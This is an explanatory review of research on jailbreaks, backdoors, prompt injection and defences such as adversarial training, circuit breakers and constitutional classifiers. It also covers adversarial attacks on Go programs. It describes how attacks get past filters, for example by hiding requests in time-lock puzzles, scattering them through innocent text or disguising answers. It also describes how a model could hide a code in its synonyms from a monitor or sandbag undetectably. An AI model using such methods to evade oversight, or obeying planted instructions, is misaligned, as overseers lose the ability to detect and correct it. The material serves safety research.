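P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. Now suppose a user enters a sentence that P₋ would be much more likely to produce than P₊. By Bayes' rule, this raises the weight of P₋ in whatever comes next. If each such sentence typically multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β, a long enough prompt will overcome any starting weight above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt that brings the model's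 average behaviour within ε of the bad source's level, or makes it worse, with a length in sentences of:

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so even a large reduction in α lengthens the prompt only slightly. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives prompts of about two to seven sentences. With β at 5, making α a million times smaller would add only about three sentences.

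Other protections also raise the length an attack needs without removing the weakness. A developer's opening instructions raise it in proportion to their own length, and choosing the best of several answers adds an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. RLHF could even make attacks easier in one respect. A Llama model's β was about five times higher after RLHF than before it, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

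The theorem does not show that real models are mixtures of this kind. Nobody can extract the two sources from a model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a second model to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. Text from this second model turned a Llama chat model towards bad behaviour within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. But the guarantee weakens if the two sources become harder to tell apart as the prompt grows, and it does not apply if training removes the bad source completely. It also covers only the model's next sentence, so a model that can be pushed into one offensive remark might still be unable to carry out a long harmful plan.

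### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer can hide bad behaviour much more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the company has hidden a backdoor in it. With a secret key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

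Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The modified classifier checks whether an input carries a valid digital signature, the kind of cryptographic proof that software companies attach to genuine updates. If the signature is valid, the trainer controls the output. Otherwise, the classifier works as before. A tester can run any number of tests, but finding even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ would require forging a signature, which nobody can do in a practical amount of time under standard cryptographic assumptions.

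The bank might still notice the signature check by examining the model's code. For two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer, the company can avoid this by following the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampering only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the complete model and its training data. An efficient method for estimating rare failures therefore can't distinguish them either.

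This also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. Someone who found an undetectable backdoor for that method could make a classifier that passed every efficient test for robustness, even though a small change to any input could make it fail.

These backdoors are deliberate, like the trojans that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, so they are not evidence about ordinary training. The stronger proof does not cover large language models. Most experiments on language models create backdoors by adding examples to the training data. Those backdoors are probably easier to detect, because existing statistical tests can pick up some of their traces.

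A developer may also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. One option is to verify that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and generated the random numbers honestly. Another is to add random noise to every input, but this works only if the developer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are. A little further training is not reliable, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

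### What outside testing can distinguish

Two papers from 2026 study the limits of black-box testing, which judges a model by its outputs alone. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden context that testers rarely sample. For example, if the context comes up in one test out of 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests will miss it about 37% of the time. The paper proves that some error in the tester's estimate of the risk is then unavoidable, even if the tester uses earlier answers to choose later questions. It also uses cryptographic assumptions to construct safe and unsafe models that a tester with limited computing power cannot tell apart.

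Looking inside the model overcomes these barriers in the paper's mathematical setting. But Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger backdoor shows that this does not work in general. Inspection can help only where the hidden behaviour leaves a trace that an efficient method can find.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses what an evaluator can miss because it groups different outputs together. For example, if a monitor reads one message at a time and labels it harmless or suspicious, a model could hide a code in its choice of synonyms without the monitor detecting it, as long as each label came up as often as before. The paper also sets out when behaviour alone cannot reveal sandbagging. Researchers had already trained models to imitate a weaker model's test results approximately, but the paper does not show how to build a perfect imitation or an undetectable code in a real system. As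 remedies, it proposes having the evaluator sort outputs into finer categories, or adding a source of information that the tested model does not control.

### Filters with less time than the model

Developers can also place a filter around a model to block dangerous prompts or answers. The filter usually uses much less computation than the model, and an attacker can exploit this gap. The main proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) relies on time-lock puzzles, which are scrambled messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt as a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't. If such puzzles exist, then for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from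 innocent ones.

A weak overseer of a superhuman model is in a similar position. A filter as powerful as the model would defeat this trick, but developers would then have to align the filter. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result in which the attacker and the model use cryptographic keys. These versions hold even against filters with much more computing power, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

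Filters for answers have more information to work with, and are easy to build when anyone can recognise a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues study cases where harm is difficult to judge, such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They show that for any model, there could be another with a similar running time whose harmful answers no efficient filter could distinguish from the first model's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model. But in the proof they choose the standard of harm as well as the second model, so the result does not apply to harms that people or programs can readily identify.

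Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter without access to a model's internals can protect every possible model from harmful prompts. They acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways, since it has to solve hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside. They still conclude that such filtering is impossible in principle, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports. A filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model, and the proof doesn't estimate how many would get through.

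## Defences for language models, and how they fare against adaptive attacks

Researchers have to build a defence and then try to break it to find out how many attacks get past it. A developer can train the model on attacks that have succeeded against it, or train its internal computations so that harmful answers become incoherent. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs.

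### Adversarial training and the injury classifier

In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail, add them to its training data with the correct labels, and train it again. This is meant to teach the model what the failures have in common, so that it also behaves well on inputs that nobody found.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a project that Paul Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used an injury in a story as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to describe a character being injured, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The aim was to let no injuries through.

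The team trained its first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

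After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had collected, and failures became harder to find. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The failures also became less blatant. In a small sample, the worst passage that fooled the original classifier mentioned a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that a character's father had died.

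However, doubling the search time would not stop a determined attacker. Redwood's researchers used the same tool with different tactics and produced passages describing direct injuries that fooled their classifiers. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so the extra training had probably left old weaknesses in place.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both did well mainly because the team had set a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This barely reduced quality, since the story generator could always write another sentence, but a developer could not be so strict on a task with only a few good answers. The team had labelled about 100,000 passages for this test, and the best and worst classifiers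 differed by one miss.

Redwood's method also needs an overseer who can recognise any failure after looking closely enough. Contractors can do this for injuries in a story, but nobody could supply the labels for the million lines of code in OpenAI's example.

### Training on internal representations

Attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the harmful answers they want have more in common. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore trained on the answers instead of the attacks. Their method works on the model's activations:

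1. The developer collects harmful text in one set, and ordinary conversations and refusals in another.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same text.
3. On harmful text, training pushes the new model's activations in a direction unrelated to the original's. On ordinary text, it keeps the two as close as possible.

If h_old and h_new are the activations of the two versions, training minimises:

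c₁ · max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ · ‖h_new − h_old‖

The first term uses the harmful text. Its cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The second term uses the ordinary text and measures the distance between the two sets of activations. Its weight, c₂, starts at zero and rises until it equals c₁. If an attack later gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, its activations diverge from the original model's, and it produces gibberish or stops.

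Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two small models, using plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answered. For a Mistral model, the average rate was 76.7% with ordinary refusal training, 31.7% with adversarial training and 9.8% with circuit breakers. For a Llama model, circuit breakers reduced it from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on a test of conversational ability hardly changed. Some of the attacks manipulated the model's internals directly, which ordinary users cannot do, so the results looked strong.

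Latent adversarial training keeps the attacker in the training loop but moves it inside the model. Each training example in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. Let f be the part of the model that turns a request into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Two steps then alternate:

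- The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), which makes the harmful answer likely.
- The trainer adjusts the model's weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), which makes the refusal likely even with δ in place.

L is the usual training loss, and a limit on the size of δ stops the attacker from simply scrambling the model. The training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

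The attacker does not need to find a prompt that would cause the perturbation δ. Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training also did not need a real input. Searching activations also takes much less compute than searching text. On a Llama 2 model, Sheshadri and colleagues needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than an adversarial training method that searched for attacking text.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which changes the model's internal activations during training, and made similar changes to the input embeddings. Attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 3.3% of the time, down from 14.3% with refusal training alone. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The researchers still jailbroke the model by hand, though they found it hard.

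They also used the method to weaken planted backdoors without knowing the trigger, though they needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour. Circuit breakers have the same requirement, since someone has to supply the harmful text. Developers can supply such text for weapons recipes, which people already recognise as dangerous, but this would be much harder for sabotage that only a superhuman programmer could devise.

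### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic has put the most published effort into separate classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most questions in a field. These matter more than one-off successes because someone making a chemical weapon, for instance, would need reliable answers about many separate steps. The defence takes three steps to build:

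1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. It might permit school chemistry and forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. The developer then varies them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques.
3. The developer trains one classifier to block harmful requests and another to score the answer after every token, so that it can cut off an answer partway through.

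Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (range 3,242 to 7,417). They knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Many of the better reports did well by exploiting the automatic grader, for example with very long answers.

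But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including types they had left out of its training. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the practical version was tested on a fixed set of attacks.

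The 86% also depends on which attacks Sharma and colleagues chose. They kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. When they took a random sample of the prompts that people had written against the prototype, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. The prototype's two classifiers reduced that to 0.5%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing had found attacks that broke the original design. Some attackers got a harmful request past the first classifier by scattering it through innocent material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3%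 under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced capability less.

Their first remedy was a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. It worked better but used more compute, so they added a lighter classifier to decide which conversations needed further checking. The final version replaces the lighter classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

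| System | Cost of safeguards, relative to the original design | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
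| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found one such flaw in about 1,736 hours of work on the final system. The savings in compute are clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. With one flaw in 198,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the original design. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort.

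The probe has access to the model's internals, so Ball and colleagues' proof does not cover it. It also seems less likely to miss the same attacks as the other layer, since Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. But all these systems look for subjects that someone listed in advance, so they would not catch a superhuman model doing harm in a way its developers had not thought to describe.

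### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Most published defences have faced much weaker tests than Anthropic's. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve of them, tailoring the attacks to each defence's design (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

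The automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes attack prompts, tries them on the protected model, scores the results and uses the best prompts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the most promising prompts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to write prompts that succeed. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

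| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the activations behind harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ; MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100%; 96% |
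| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether untrusted text distracts the model from repeating a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy task and flags repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

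Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that the original scores were a poor guide to how the defences would fare against adaptive attacks. For example, a standard set of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time.

The defences failed for several reasons. A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others. Adversarial training of image classifiers gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kind of attack it searched for. Latent adversarial training does search this way, but it was not among the twelve defences. Detectors struggle because a planted instruction can read like an ordinary office notice, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of harmless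 text. MELON relied on the attacker not knowing about its dummy task. An attacker who knew could write instructions that took effect only in the real run.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust. The best evidence testers can offer is that they tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who attacked, what they knew and how long they tried. Anthropic's red-teaming does fairly well by this standard because its participants knew the design and could earn money, but the outside experts still got further than the paid volunteers.

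The attacker's skill matters most for superalignment. The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Someone who had tested only with the search would have concluded that about a third of those scenarios were safe. People might make the same mistake if they used their own attacks to judge whether a defence could withstand a superhuman model.

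### How the score depends on the test

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large compute budget. They count a defence as broken if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day, even if needing those resources would deter most criminals. In July 2026, FAR AI instead estimated how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives figures of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,500 attacks on each model found no universal jailbreak, which FAR AI reports as a cost above $14,200. FAR AI built these attacks by combining more than 60 publicly known techniques. A tailored attack might cost less, so the $14,200 figure applies only to this particular search.

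The ranking of models can depend on the kind of attack. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single messages succeeded 18.1% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 64.9% of the time against Amazon's Nova Micro. The order reversed in longer conversations, where attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time against Gemini and 30.9% of the time against Nova.

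Developers publish different measurements, which makes their defences harder to compare. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark of planted instructions. OpenAI published a single score against known attacks, and Google published no score for this kind of attack.

### Agents and public competitions

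Public competitions supply many more attackers than a laboratory can hire. In March and April 2025, UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan invited people to try to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 anonymised models acting as agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, about 3.4% of attempts.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's competitions, Zou gave a much higher attack success rate of 100%, along with one violation in every 25 chats. The 100% is presumably the rate per target, not per attempt. Zou also reported that between 15% and 50% of attacks on one model worked on others.

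A 2026 competition focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Participants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all. Concealment matters because a user who sees an agent do something strange can stop it. If the agent finishes the user's task normally while leaking a password, the user has no reason to check for an attack.

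### Comparing models in late 2026

Gray Swan now collects its results in a public database, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which by early December 2026 held reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. It also covers a competition held that November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 2.8% of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

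The tracker's results for indirect prompt injection vary much more between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nemotron. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

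UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these percentages as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, meaning the chance that at least one of them works rather than the success rate per attempt. If the attacks succeeded independently, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack, and 2.3% to about one success in 650. An attacker who tried 150 such attacks on the best model would then have about a 21% chance of success. The true chance may be lower because real attacks are not independent, and a model that resists one will often resist similar ones.

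A developer could truthfully advertise a lower failure rate by counting fewer attempts. For example, on a Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, while the chance of at least one success in 15 attacks was 2.0%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

Gray Swan builds its benchmarks from attacks used in its competitions and runs them on each new model. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it tests a new defence mostly with attacks people wrote before seeing it. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a low score on such a benchmark is best read as resistance to known kinds of attack.

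Safeguards outside the model can lower the attack success rate further. In one of Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent succeeded 3.7% of the time. When Anthropic added detectors for planted instructions and a classifier that reviewed risky actions, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The rule gives no bound for an attacker who studies the detectors first.

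## Whether more capable systems become more robust: Go programs and scaling studies

The objection that more capable systems will become robust on their own is easiest to test on programs that already perform far beyond human level, as Go programs have for years. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking program, or adversary, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though amateurs beat the adversary.

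### How a weak program beats KataGo

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which should remove any weakness that is easy to find, because a copy that exploits it wins the game.

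The adversary learned differently:

1. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The training used only the adversary's own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This meant running the network on chosen positions, but it did not require access to the weights.
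3. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

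They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a second adversary that used a different method. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. The table gives the results against KataGo without the passing rule.

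| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but it still loses most games even with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so we know it wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo and not by being a strong player.

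People can use the same method. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving KataGo nine free stones, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs. The adversary itself transferred less well to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

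### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack in progress. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new adversaries against each.

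| Defence | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 91%, with a new kind of attack | 512 |
| Same version | 65%, with a ring attack | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 56%, with a ring attack | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 81%, with a ring attack | 512 |
| Same program | 42%, with a different ring attack | 65,536 |
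| Different network architecture | 78%, with a ring attack | 65,536 |

The new kind of attack in the first row leads KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to new ones. Training one of these new adversaries took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. But that adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

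The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that its type of network judges whether stones are safe based on small areas of the board, which fails on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost to ring attacks. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without further training. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter certain positions.

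Defending against a known attack took little computation in all these experiments, but the defence did not generalise. Rings of different sizes, or with different stones inside them, look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but in their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They suggest searching for attacks inside the network, as latent adversarial training does, or training against a varied population of opponents.

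### Model size and the cost of attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness changes with size in two families of language models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained most of the models as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding a short string of text optimised by a program to cause a mistake. The attack success rate was the share of texts that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards.

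Larger models were often, but not consistently, more robust. When models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger chat models were better at resisting harmful requests, which Howe and colleagues attribute to safety training that the classifiers had not received.

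Adversarial training helped much more consistently. Five rounds, each with 200 newly attacked texts, lowered the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They also generalised better to attacks that inserted the string slightly before the end of the text instead of at the end, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

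Howe and colleagues then compared the costs to each side. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Their results roughly follow:

A ≈ c · D^s, with s less than 1

If s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute on training would only double the compute the attacker needs. So for every model size studied, the attacker gains when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. But c rises with model size. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than defending it.

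This is the best quantitative support for the view that scale will help defenders, but it is a long extrapolation from small classifiers. The attacker in these experiments had to find a new string for each text, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for many requests. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a study of chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, gives little reason to expect a quick reversal. It reports that larger models take more resources to attack but are not necessarily harder to jailbreak to the same degree, and that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

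### Which robustness scores rise with ability

Benchmarks labelled as tests of adversarial robustness can show opposite effects of scale. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability, since a developer could present progress on these as progress on safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests into one ability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. For image classifiers, they measured ability by ordinary accuracy.

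In the table, a higher robustness score always means a safer model. A correlation of 100% would mean the capability and robustness rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less robust.

| Benchmark | Type of adversarial input | Correlation with ability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
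| AdvGLUE | Typos, replaced words and paraphrases | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Text strings optimised to prevent a refusal | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | Not given |
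| PGD | Small, optimised changes to images | −41.8% | Not given |

The benchmarks with high correlations contain difficult inputs that a more knowledgeable model should handle better. The ordinary questions from which AdvGLUE was made had a 61.7% correlation with ability, so the adversarial changes added little that ability doesn't explain. Jailbreaks and optimised image changes are more relevant to superalignment, and more capable models were no more robust to them.

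These results do not establish that greater ability made the models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and two of the three jailbreak results fall in that range. A very weak model may also resist a jailbreak only because it cannot produce a useful harmful answer. Ren and colleagues treat the jailbreak correlations as low and conclude that these benchmarks measure something other than general ability.

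### More time to reason

A developer can also use more computation each time a model answers, without making the model larger. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, much as KataGo searches ahead before a move. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer made them harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

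In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage where an attacker could write anything. For example, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or add one to the correct answer. In another test, the model used a web page containing planted instructions to answer a question. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of attacks that succeeded usually fell towards zero. Giving the attacker more examples or more attempts raised the success rate again.

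Longer reasoning did little against an attacking model that rewrote requests for harmful information. The attacker needed only a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request, so answering it might not have broken any rule, but the automatic grader still counted the answer as a successful attack. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but still cannot settle what an unclear law should have said.

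They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. People needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed is useful, but attacks still succeeded far more often than on arithmetic, where success rates were near zero. An attacker may also be able to get the model to reason less, and one prompt designed to do this worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers could detect such attacks by watching for unusually short reasoning.

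In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated OpenAI's experiment on 12 openly available models with reasoning limits between 100 and 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. With longer reasoning, it also became better at keeping secrets in its instructions from users. As in OpenAI's study, longer reasoning did not help against harmful requests.

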